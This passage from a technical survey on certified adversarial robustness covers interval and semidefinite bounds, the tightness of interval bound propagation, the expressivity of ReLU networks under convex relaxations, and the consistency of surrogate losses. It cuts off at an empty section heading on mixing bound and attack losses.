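A bound can be much looser on one trained network than on another. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, Raghunathan and colleagues compared a network trained on the gradient-based semidefinite bound with one trained on the linear bound. Each bound left more than 90% of the test images uncertified on the other network. Most of these failures must come from loose bounds, because each network's own bound limited its error under any attack to 35% or less.

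The new semidefinite relaxation gives useful bounds even on networks trained for other bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues applied it to 1,000 random test images on networks trained in the same two ways, and on a four-layer network trained against PGD. The table gives the error under PGD and the share of images each method failed to certify.

| | Trained on gradient-based bound | Trained on linear bound | Trained against PGD |
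|---|---|---|---|
| error under PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| new semidefinite bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| linear bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| gradient-based bound | 35% | 93% | – |

The linear bound certified only 3% of the images for the first network, but at least 80% were robust. For the PGD-trained network, it certified none, although at least 82% were robust. A vacuous bound is therefore no evidence that a network is fragile. Part of the bound's failure on the PGD-trained network may come from the hidden units' ranges, which the researchers computed with interval arithmetic for both methods.

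PGD reached an average margin of −1.2 on the images that the new bound could not certify, compared with −4.5 on the certified images. So many of the uncertified images were close to being misclassified, and a stronger attack might succeed on some of them.

The linear bound is exact when no unit is unstable, and training on it reduces the number of unstable units. On a typical image, about 20% of the hidden units were unstable in the network trained on the linear bound, compared with 75% in the one trained on the gradient-based bound. The gradient-based bound is loose because it covers the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, but a network can be robust if it is flat near real images, even if it is steep elsewhere.

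The new bound is far too slow for training, at about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor. The linear program took about 5 minutes.

### How training removes slack

Training on a bound can lower it without making the network more robust. To see how, multiply $x_2$ by a trainable weight $a$ between 0 and 1 in the example network:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + a x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - a x_2).$$

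On the right-hand edge of the square, $h_1 + h_2 = (1 + ax_2) + (1 - ax_2) = 2$. No other point gives a larger sum, so the worst-case margin is −0.5 for every $a$, even though the bounds depend on $a$.

| Method | Bound on $h_1 + h_2$ | Margin bound, $a = 0.5$ | Margin bound, $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | $2$ | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| semidefinite | $1 + \sqrt{1 + a^2}$ | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| linear | $2 + a$ | 0 | −0.50 |
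| interval | $2 + 2a$ | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The true worst-case loss has a slope of zero with respect to $a$, so gradient descent on it would leave this weight unchanged. Gradient descent on any of the three relaxations would reduce $a$, and the slope is steepest for the interval bound. The interval bound certifies the point once $a$ falls below 0.25, but the slope of its loss stays between 0.76 and 1.0 from there down to zero. The slope for the semidefinite bound decreases as $a$ shrinks.

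At $a = 0$ all the bounds are exact, but the network ignores $x_2$, so the inputs $(0.8, 0)$ and $(0.8, 2)$ both have a margin of −0.9. At $a = 1$ their margins are −0.9 and +0.3, so the network can assign them to different classes. If the training data contained inputs like these with different labels, their losses would increase $a$ again, and training would end in a compromise between accuracy and tight bounds.

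Adding a penalty for looseness would push $a$ toward 0 more strongly. Zhu and colleagues found that comparing the relaxed and real values of the hidden units worked better than comparing only the margins. In this example, the relaxed problem has an optimal point at $(1, 0)$, where each hidden unit has a real output of 1 and a relaxed output of $1 + a/2$, so the two match only when $a = 0$.

### Cancellation and lost accuracy

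In the example, $x_2$ adds $a$ to one unit and subtracts it from the other, so its effects cancel in the sum when both units are on. Interval arithmetic takes absolute values in every layer, which removes the minus sign before the terms can cancel. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this effect with a ratio they call tightness. For a linear network with weight matrices $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ and an input box with radius $\epsilon$ in every coordinate, it is

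$$\tau = \frac{\text{exact radius of the output}}{\text{interval radius of the output}} = \frac{|W^{(2)} W^{(1)}|\,\mathbf{1}}{|W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|\,\mathbf{1}},$$

with one ratio for each output. A value of 1 means that interval bounds are exact. A ReLU network is linear in a small enough ball around almost every input, so the same ratio applies there after removing the units that are off. In the example network near $(0.5, 0)$, where both units are on, the tightness is $1/(1+a)$. It is 0.5 at $a = 1$ and rises to 1 as $a$ falls to zero.

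A two-layer linear network has exact interval bounds if and only if, for each input and output, the nonzero contributions through the different hidden units all have the same sign, so that none cancel. This is a severe restriction. For example, no network without zero weights can satisfy it and compute the two outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Each hidden unit would have to contribute negatively from $x_2$ to the second output and positively for the other three pairs of input and output, so the product of its four contributions would be negative. But that product contains each of the unit's four weights twice, so it must be positive.

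With $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, by the same argument, we can choose only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs freely, or 19 out of 100 when $d = 10$. We can avoid this restriction with zero weights, since a second layer that merely copies the first causes no cancellation.

Randomly initialised networks are far from meeting this condition. Mao and colleagues calculated an average tightness of about 0.056 for a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units. Tightness falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. Their proof that interval training raises tightness covers only linear networks and relies on restrictive assumptions about the gradients, and the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

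The next table gives results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R trains mainly on attacks and uses interval bounds only as a weak penalty. Its accuracy figures come from earlier work.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
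| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At the smaller radius, IBP training gave an ordinary accuracy 18 percentage points lower than PGD training. It also gave a lower certified accuracy than IBP-R, even though IBP's bounds were much tighter. Mao and colleagues certified their networks with complete verification, so loose interval bounds at test time cannot explain this. Researchers call the effect over-regularisation, meaning that the training loss restricts the weights more than robustness requires. At 8/255 the tighter bounds helped, and IBP had the higher certified accuracy. When Mao and colleagues varied the radius on a smaller network, IBP similarly lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and raised it from 0.01 upwards.

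Balauca and colleagues provide more direct evidence that slack in the bound lowers certified accuracy. They trained the same MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.1$ with three bounds, using RGS to reduce some of the optimisation problems of the tighter ones. Certified accuracy rose as the bounds got tighter, from 90.5% for IBP to 90.7% for CROWN-IBP and 91.9% for CROWN. With ordinary gradients, IBP had the highest certified accuracy, at 91.2%.

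Tightness does not depend on the size of the weights. If each first-layer weight in the example has size $w$ and each output weight has size $v$, the slack of the interval bound is $2vw$. Halving $w$ halves the slack but leaves the tightness at 0.5. Gradient descent can reduce slack by shrinking all the weights or by removing cancellation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues observed the shrinkage when they trained on a linear relaxation at large radii. The tightness figures are evidence that training removes cancellation.

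### What networks with tight bounds can compute

The lost accuracy could reflect a hard limit, if no network with tight bounds were able to represent a good classifier. But slack depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. In the original example, we can replace $h_1 + h_2$ with

$$\min(2,\, h_1 + h_2) = 2 - \text{ReLU}(2 - h_1 - h_2).$$

The extra ReLU doesn't change the network's output on the square, where $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 2. The interval for $h_1 + h_2$ is still 0 to 4, but the ReLU cuts it to 0 to 2, which lowers the interval bound on the margin from 1.5 to the exact value, −0.5. The drawback is that the network can no longer predict the class that is wrong on the square for any input, even outside the square.

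The table summarizes several theorems about what is possible in general. "Exact" means that the bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every input box, except in the last row, where the result on the right holds even for a single box.

| Relaxation | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| interval | any continuous function, to within any positive error | exact bounds for $\lvert x \rvert$ |
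| triangle for each unit | exact bounds for convex or monotone piecewise linear functions of one input | exact bounds for $\max(x, y)$ |
| all units of a layer jointly | for every continuous piecewise linear function, some network with exact bounds | exact bounds for every network |

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reviews the two interval results. In the positive one, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and every $\delta > 0$, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds on every box within $\delta$ of the function's true minimum and maximum. Suppose a continuous margin function for two classes stays below −0.2 on the balls around all training inputs. With $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem gives a network whose interval bounds are below −0.1 on all those balls, so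 every training input has a certificate.

Mirman and colleagues later proved that no ReLU network can compute $|x|$ with exact interval bounds on every interval. Interval analysis of the usual network, $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, gives an upper bound of $2r$ on the interval from $-r$ to $r$, twice the true maximum.

A small construction shows how the two results fit together. For $x$ between −1 and 1, cut $|x|$ into $N$ slices of height $1/N$:

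$$|x| = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \min\Big(\tfrac{1}{N},\; \text{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{k}{N}\big) + \text{ReLU}\big(-x - \tfrac{k}{N}\big)\Big).$$

As above, one more ReLU computes each minimum. On the interval from $-r$ to $r$, the slices that lie entirely below $r$ have an exact upper limit of $1/N$, because the minimum removes any double counting. The slices above $r$ have an upper limit of 0. Only the slice that contains $r$ can have an upper limit that is too high, by at most $1/(2N)$. The error is also at most $1/(2N)$ on every other interval between −1 and 1. With $N = 10$, the network has 30 hidden units and an error of at most 0.05. Adding units can make the error as small as we like, but by Mirman and colleagues' theorem, no finite number makes it zero everywhere.

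The triangle relaxation is exact for $|x|$ even with the usual two units, because their upper lines add up to the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Baader and colleagues prove that it can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input that is convex or monotone. They also show that, for the same convex function, exponentially more networks have exact bounds under the triangle relaxation than under a version of CROWN with a fixed lower line. They suggest that training on tighter relaxations could therefore find better networks, if the optimisation problems can be overcome.

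With two inputs, exactness fails even for very simple functions. Consider

$$\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The upper line for the ReLU is $(x - y + 1)/2$, so the relaxation allows $(x + y + 1)/2$, which reaches 1.5 at $(1, 1)$. The true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem on every box. The function itself is easy to bound, since it increases with both inputs and its maximum is always at the upper corner of the box. The result is also compatible with the approximation theorem of 2020, which carries over to triangles because they are tighter than intervals. A network for $\max(x, y)$ can have triangle bounds with an error as small as we like, but not zero on every box.

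A multi-neuron relaxation treats several units of a layer together. The tightest version uses the convex hull of the layer's input-output pairs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. For one hidden layer this version is exact, because the margin is linear in the hidden values and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, so it gives −0.5 for the example network. Verification is NP-hard even for one hidden layer, so computing the convex hull is also hard in general.

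With more layers, even this relaxation can fail. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, construct an example on the same square, here with the sign of the output reversed:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \quad m = -|u_1 - 1| - |u_2 - 1|.$$

Two corners of the square produce the hidden values $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Their midpoint $(1, 1)$ lies in the convex hull, although no input produces it. At $(1, 1)$ the margin would be 0, while the true maximum is −1. A layerwise relaxation passes a convex set to the next layer, so it can't exclude the midpoint. No relaxation of this type can therefore certify the network, even though the network is robust.

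Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that the problem remains if a relaxation covers any fixed number of layers at once. It also remains for sigmoid and tanh units. They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has at least one network that some layerwise multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. The failures occur in particular networks, and a different network for the same function may avoid them. The triangle relaxation has no such guarantee, since it does not exactly bound any network for $\max(x, y)$.

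None of these limits forces certified training to lose as much accuracy as it does in practice, because bounds with small errors are enough for certification. The theorems do not show that gradient descent will find suitable networks, or that the networks will be small. The construction for $|x|$ needs more units for each gain in precision, and size seems to matter in experiments. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST using IBP at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Widening each layer from 100 to 400 units raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9% and ordinary accuracy from 85.7% to 90.3%, while tightness fell from 0.87 to 0.80. Doubling the width of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$ raised certified accuracy only from 55.9% to 56.2%.

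## Whether minimising the surrogate minimises worst-case error

A bound loss close to zero guarantees a low worst-case error, but sometimes no classifier can bring the loss close to zero. If an input carries either of two labels with equal probability, its average cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$ for every classifier. The bound on the error, which is the loss divided by $\ln 2$, is then at least 100% and gives no information. Minimising the loss could still lead to the classifier with the fewest errors, and for most common surrogates it does when nobody perturbs the inputs. With an adversary, no convex loss, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss, has this property for every data distribution.

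### Consistency and calibration

The risk of a loss is its average over the distribution of inputs and labels. A surrogate is consistent if, for every distribution and every sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the error also approaches its minimum. In the adversarial version, the surrogate risk and the error both use the worst case over the epsilon-ball around each input. The minima are usually over all functions, not just those a particular network can compute.

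Calibration is the same requirement at a single input. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, explain that a consistent loss is always calibrated, and that without an adversary a calibrated loss is also consistent, because one can choose the best score at each input separately. With an adversary, the score at one point affects the loss at every input whose ball contains that point, so the scores can no longer be chosen separately and a calibrated loss may be inconsistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, use "consistency" for a property that older papers on ordinary classification often call calibration.

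With two classes, A and B, let $g$ be the score of A minus the score of B. The margin is $g$ when B is correct and $-g$ when A is correct. Write $\ell(m)$ for the loss at margin $m$. If A has probability $p$ at some input, the average loss there is

$$p\,\ell(-g) + (1-p)\,\ell(g).$$

For cross-entropy and $p = 0.75$, this is lowest at $g = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which predicts the more likely class. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that, without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at margin zero and has a positive slope there. The hinge loss and cross-entropy both meet these conditions.

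At $p = 0.5$ every convex loss is lowest at $g = 0$, where the two classes tie. If a tie counted as an error for both labels, this classifier would always be wrong, while always predicting A would be wrong only half the time. No convex loss would then be consistent, even without an adversary. Meunier and colleagues therefore assign ties to a fixed class, as do Frank and Niles-Weed, and we do the same when discussing consistency.

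### A counterexample for convex losses

A score difference near zero becomes a problem when its sign can change within the ball. Take the example network with the constant lowered from 2.5 to 1, and use its output as the score difference:

$$g(x) = h_1 + h_2 - 1.$$

Over the square around $(0,0)$ with $\epsilon = 1$, $g$ ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose all the data lie at $(0,0)$, where each label has probability 1/2. The worst-case margin is then 1 for either label. Dividing $g$ by $n$ reduces both margins to $1/n$, so the worst-case cross-entropy has the average

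$$\ln\big(1 + e^{1/n}\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \ln 2 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

No classifier can have a surrogate risk below $\ln 2$, since the loss at the centre alone averages at least that much. The sequence therefore approaches the minimum surrogate risk. But for every $n$ the adversary can find a point where the network predicts A and another where it predicts B, so the worst-case error is 1, compared with 1/2 for a constant classifier.

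At $n = 10$ the network's worst-case cross-entropy is 0.744. A constant classifier with $g = 1$ has a higher loss, 0.813, but half the network's error. The argument works for any continuous convex loss that rises with the margin, because $\ell(1/n)$ approaches $\ell(0)$ and, by convexity, the average cannot fall below $\ell(0)$.

The limit of the sequence, $g = 0$ everywhere, has an error of only 1/2 under the fixed tie rule. It minimises both the loss and the error, but the failure affects classifiers that come close to minimising the loss. This matters because training produces approximate minimisers. Frank and Niles-Weed point out that without an adversary it is enough to study exact minimisers.

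Their own counterexample, adapted from Meunier and colleagues, spreads both classes uniformly over a ball of radius $R$ and sets $\epsilon = 2R$, so the adversary can move any input to any other. The function equals $1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else. Changing the prediction at a single point doubles the worst-case error.

### The counterexample with margin bounds

Frank and Niles-Weed analyse the exact worst-case loss, as do the other papers on consistency discussed here. Below, we extend the counterexample to losses based on bounds.

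Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by $n$ divides every margin and its bound by $n$. This holds whether the bounds come from Lipschitz constants, the semidefinite program, linear relaxations or intervals, because the ranges of the hidden units do not depend on the last layer. As $n$ grows, any finite margin bounds therefore shrink to zero, and the bound loss approaches $\ln 2$. In the example, the bound loss cannot average less than $\ln 2$, since it is at least the worst-case loss. So the scaled networks also approach the minimum of the bound loss, while their worst-case error stays at 1.

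For the network above, interval arithmetic gives margin bounds of 3 when B is correct and 1 when A is correct.

| Classifier | Worst-case cross-entropy | Interval bound loss | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| network, $n = 1$ | 1.313 | 2.181 | 1 |
| network, $n = 10$ | 0.744 | 0.799 | 1 |
| network, $n = 100$ | 0.698 | 0.703 | 1 |
| constant, $g = 1$ | 0.813 | 0.813 | 1/2 |

Slack in the bound raises the initial loss, but the slack shrinks along with the scores and does not change the limit, so a tighter relaxation would not remove the problem.

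### Losses that are consistent

Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated against an adversary, for any positive $\epsilon$. Since every consistent loss is calibrated, no convex loss is consistent either. They traced the failure to inputs where both labels are equally likely, because a calibrated loss must not be lowest at a score difference of zero there. They conjectured that certain non-convex losses that meet this condition are consistent.

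Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture with a complete characterisation. They assume that the loss is continuous and non-negative, never falls as the margin rises, and tends to zero as the margin goes to minus infinity. Such a loss is consistent against an adversary if and only if

$$\inf_g \; \tfrac12\big[\ell(g) + \ell(-g)\big] \;<\; \ell(0).$$

In other words, when both labels are equally likely, a nonzero score must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss never meets this condition, because its average over two opposite margins is at least its value at zero.

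| Loss | Formula | $\ell(0)$ | Lowest average | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hinge | $\max(0, 1+m)$ | 1 | 1 | no |
| cross-entropy | $\ln(1+e^m)$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| shifted sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-m-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | $\min(1, \max(0, 1+m/\rho))$ | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The ordinary sigmoid shows that non-convexity does not guarantee that minimising a loss minimises worst-case error. Its values at $g$ and $-g$ add up to 1, so their average equals the loss at a margin of zero, and committing to a class does not lower that average. Shifting the sigmoid to the left raises the loss at a margin of zero.

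The proof that the condition is sufficient uses an optimal attack, which moves each input by at most $\epsilon$ to make the two classes as hard as possible to tell apart. Classifiers that approach the lowest worst-case surrogate risk must also approach the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data. If the condition holds, a score difference close to zero raises the expected surrogate loss above its minimum, whatever the label probabilities, so these classifiers produce such differences on a vanishing share of the attacked data. This rules out sequences of classifiers like the one in the counterexample.

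The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for a margin of zero or more, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of $-\rho$, and stays at 0 below that. For this loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that

$$\text{excess worst-case error} \;\le\; \text{excess worst-case } \rho\text{-margin risk},$$

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. The reason is short. The loss is never below the error. The minimum of its risk also equals the minimum error, because a classifier whose score difference is always $\rho$ or $-\rho$ has a loss equal to its error. Subtracting the same minimum from both sides preserves the inequality.

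The same reasoning partly carries over to margin bounds. Let $R$ be the worst-case error, $B$ the average ρ-margin loss evaluated at margin bounds, and $R^*$ and $B^*$ their lowest values over a given set of networks. Since $R \le B$ for every network,

$$R - R^* \;\le\; (B - B^*) + (B^* - R^*).$$

Training can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is zero only if some sequence of networks brings $B$ down to the lowest worst-case error, which requires tight bounds. In the counterexample, constant classifiers with $|g| \ge \rho$ have exact bounds and a loss of 1/2, while every network that changes its prediction within the ball has a loss of 1.

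However, the ρ-margin loss is hard to train on because it is flat above zero, so an input with a positive margin bound contributes no gradient. At the original example network's interval bound of 1.5, the slope is 0.82 for cross-entropy, 0.07 for the shifted sigmoid in the table and zero for the ρ-margin loss. The consistent losses therefore have some of the difficulty that surrogates were meant to avoid.

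### Networks of limited size

A real network can compute only some functions, and the best of these may behave differently from the best function overall. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) studies such restricted classes for perturbations in a Euclidean ball. Its main negative result is that the worst-case version of a convex loss that rises with the margin is not calibrated for any class that contains the zero function and can, for each input, give either label to the whole ball around it. The result applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, provided every input is further than $\epsilon$ from the origin.

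Awasthi and colleagues count ties as errors for both labels. Meunier and colleagues criticise this convention because it makes convex losses fail even without an adversary. The counterexample above does not depend on the convention, since the network takes both strictly positive and strictly negative values within the ball.

Awasthi and colleagues also proved that the worst-case ρ-margin loss is calibrated for the same type of network if the output weights can be arbitrarily large. However, they showed that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers through the origin with a weight vector of length 1. The worst-case version of such a loss is also not consistent for these classifiers if the loss never falls as the margin rises, and this result covers the ρ-margin loss.

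To prove this, they place inputs on the unit disk and label them with a linear classifier. They then flip labels at random, with probabilities chosen asymmetrically so that the original classifier still has the lowest worst-case error. Minimising the surrogate gives a classifier that points in a quite different direction. The result also refuted a 2020 paper by Bao and colleagues, which had inferred consistency from calibration for linear classifiers.

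This does not contradict Frank and Niles-Weed, who minimise over all functions. A linear classifier with a weight vector of fixed norm cannot increase its scores in one region without changing them elsewhere, so minimising the surrogate means accepting a higher loss on some inputs to lower it on others. The same may happen in a network of fixed size. Awasthi and colleagues do obtain consistency for the ρ-margin loss under additional conditions, including that the restricted class attains the minimum of the surrogate.

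### Data for which convex losses work

Convex losses fail only on certain distributions. The simplest safe case is data for which some classifier has a worst-case error of zero, as happens whenever every input of one class is more than $2\epsilon$ from every input of the other. Meunier and colleagues proved that when such a classifier exists, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent with one. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) shows that the worst-case error is then at most the excess surrogate risk divided by $\ell(0)$, which is again $\ln 2$ for cross-entropy.

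When some error is unavoidable, a surrogate risk bound caps the excess error at a function of the excess surrogate risk. Without an adversary, the excess error is at most the excess risk for the hinge loss. For cross-entropy, it is at most the square root of twice the excess risk, so an excess risk of 0.01 still allows an excess error of about 0.14.

Frank's adversarial bounds depend on the label probabilities after an optimal attack. Suppose these probabilities differ from 1/2 by at least $\alpha$ at almost every attacked input, and let $C(p)$ be the lowest average loss when one class has probability $p$. If $C(\tfrac12 - \alpha) < \ell(0)$, then

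$$\text{excess worst-case error} \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\ell(0) - C(\tfrac12 - \alpha)} \cdot \text{excess worst-case surrogate risk}.$$

In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two intervals at least $2\epsilon$ apart. Class A has probability 1/4 in one interval and 3/4 in the other. An optimal attack can leave the inputs unchanged, so $\alpha = 1/4$. The constant multiplying the excess risk is then about 5.2 for the hinge loss and 20 for cross-entropy. Frank notes that the factor $(3+\sqrt5)/2$ may not be the best possible. For the ρ-margin loss, the formula with $\alpha = 0$ gives 5.2, while the direct argument gives 1.

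Low label noise in the original data does not guarantee low noise after an attack. For example, suppose two equally common classes, A and B, follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −0.5 and 0.5. An optimal attack moves each class by $\epsilon$ towards the other. The table gives the share of attacked inputs whose probability of belonging to class A lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

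| $\epsilon$ | Distance between the attacked means | Share with nearly even labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 100% |

For every $\epsilon$ below 0.5, convex losses that are consistent without an adversary remain consistent for these data, because the class probabilities are exactly even at only one point. But the guaranteed rate gets worse as more inputs have nearly even probabilities. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacked classes coincide and consistency fails.

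For data with a probability density, the general condition is that the best classifier under attack is unique, apart from regions where the choice of label never affects the worst-case error. Frank shows that this is equivalent to there being an optimal attack under which the labels are equally likely only on a set of probability zero. Frank also derives a rate that applies whenever this condition holds and depends on how much of the attacked data has nearly even label probabilities.

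Frank calls the standard counterexample "fairly atypical", and the exact theory is somewhat reassuring for image classification. Researchers try to choose $\epsilon$ small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label. If they succeed, the balls around two images with different labels cannot overlap, so some function has zero worst-case error. Convex losses are then consistent over all functions, but a network of limited size may be unable to represent such a function.

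With a bound loss, separated data may not be enough. In another example of our own, we keep the hidden layer of the example network fixed and train only the last layer, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, on the inputs $(2, 0)$ with label B and $(3.5, 0)$ with label A. The balls do not touch, and $g = h_1 + h_2 - 5.5$ classifies both robustly, with a worst-case margin of −0.5 for each. But interval arithmetic gives each hidden unit a range of 1 to 3 for the first input and 2.5 to 4.5 for the second, so it allows the hidden values $(2.75, 2.75)$ for both inputs, although neither ball produces them.

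If the last layer gives a score difference of $v$ at these hidden values, the margin bounds of the two inputs are at least $v$ and $-v$. Their sum is at least zero, so by convexity the average bound loss is at least $\ln 2$. Shrinking any last layer, even one that swaps the two classes, brings the loss down to $\ln 2$. The relaxation creates an ambiguous input that is not in the data. Training the hidden layer can remove this input, for example by setting the weights on $x_2$ to zero. Minimising a convex bound loss therefore leads to a robust classifier on separated data only if the network can also keep the relaxed sets apart.

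### From the training set to new inputs

The consistency results assume access to the whole distribution, but training uses a finite sample, and accuracy under attack can be much lower on new data than on that sample. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a PGD-trained network with about 96% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on the test images.

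They study this gap through Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of some network in a class can match random signs assigned to the training inputs. A class that can match random signs well can also fit accidents of the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; \text{training average} + 2 \cdot \text{complexity} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

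where $n$ is now the number of training inputs.

For a linear classifier, the adversary adds $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ to the margin. If training limits only the Euclidean length of $w$ to $W$, $\lVert w \rVert_1$ can reach $W\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs. Yin and colleagues proved that the adversarial complexity then contains an unavoidable term of order $\epsilon W \sqrt{d/n}$. If training limits $\lVert w \rVert_1$ itself, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ disappears. They also proved that, for ReLU networks of any depth with limited spectral norms, the complexity of the exact worst-case margins grows at least in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$.

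Their bound for a computable surrogate covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any number of classes and perturbations in the maximum norm. It uses the ρ-margin loss evaluated at semidefinite margin bounds $U_j = m_j(x) + s$. The allowance $s$ is $\epsilon/2$ times the largest semidefinite value for any single class's output weights, taken with either sign. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all networks in the class satisfy

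$$\text{worst-case error} \;\le\; \hat p + \frac{T}{\rho} + \frac{2\epsilon\, b_1 b_2}{\rho\sqrt{n}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of training inputs with some $U_j \ge -\rho$, meaning those that are not certified or are certified by a margin of at most $\rho$. The complexity term $T$ comes from ordinary classification and depends on the norms of the weights and the size of the inputs, but only logarithmically on the width of the layers. The constant $b_1$ bounds the sum of the absolute first-layer weights, and $b_2$ bounds the sum of the lengths of the classes' output weight vectors.

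The third term is the price of the adversary, and we can reconstruct it from the semidefinite program. Every entry of the matrix $P$ lies between −1 and 1, so the program's value is at most the sum of the absolute entries of $M$. That sum is at most $4 b_1 b_2$, which gives $s \le 2\epsilon b_1 b_2$. Because $s$ is the same for every input, it can match random signs only through their overall imbalance, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. (Yin and colleagues repeat the misprinted matrix of Raghunathan and colleagues, but the limit on $s$ also holds for the corrected one.)

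The bound has no explicit factor of $\sqrt{d}$ because the weights are restricted, not because a surrogate replaces the exact loss. It can still depend on the dimension through $b_1$, since a hidden unit with $d$ equal weights and Euclidean norm 1 has a sum of absolute weights equal to $\sqrt{d}$. Yin and colleagues suggest penalising this sum during training. In their experiments with linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, such a penalty reduced the gap between training and test error under attack.

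The guarantee is too loose to give a useful numerical bound. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, which have a typical Euclidean length of about 9, we estimate that the term $T/\rho$ alone is well above 1 whenever $\hat p$ is below 1. The guarantee is useful for showing which properties of the weights matter.

A separate test set gives a much stronger guarantee for a single trained network, because the network was not chosen to fit those images. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 10,000 test images, the true share of inputs without a certificate exceeds the measured share by at most 1.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network was uncertified on 5.82% of test images, so its worst-case error on new images from the same distribution is at most about 7.0%.

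## Mixing the bound loss with attack losses

Training on interval bounds alone restricts a network more than robustness requires, and at small radii this lowers both its ordinary and its certified accuracy. Most recent methods therefore train on a loss between the attack loss and the interval bound loss. Such a loss can fall below the worst-case loss, so a low value no longer proves that the network is robust, and a separate verifier has to prove it after training.

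### Leaving the proof to the verifier

Interval training rewards a network for having negative interval bounds. This is stricter than necessary if a stronger verifier will check the network later. That verifier usually uses branch and bound, a complete method that starts from a relaxation and splits the problem wherever the relaxation is too loose. Each split fixes one unstable ReLU unit as either on or off, which makes that unit linear, and the verifier then bounds the two cases separately. An attack runs alongside the verifier, because a single misclassified point within the allowed perturbations disproves robustness.

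In the example network on the square around $(0,0)$, the linear relaxation gives a margin bound of 0.5, which doesn't certify the point. Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit. If that unit is off, $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ is at most 2, so the margin is at most −0.5. If it is on, the relaxation still gives a bound of 0.5, so the verifier splits on the second unit too. With both units on, the margin is $2x_1 - 2.5$, and with only the first on, it is $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$. Neither exceeds −0.5, so three cases are enough to certify the point.

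The number of cases can double with every unstable unit, so verifiers run with a time limit per image, and an image still undecided at the limit counts as uncertified. The training loss has to keep the network simple enough for the verifier to finish, but it doesn't have to make the interval bounds negative.

### Three ways to mix

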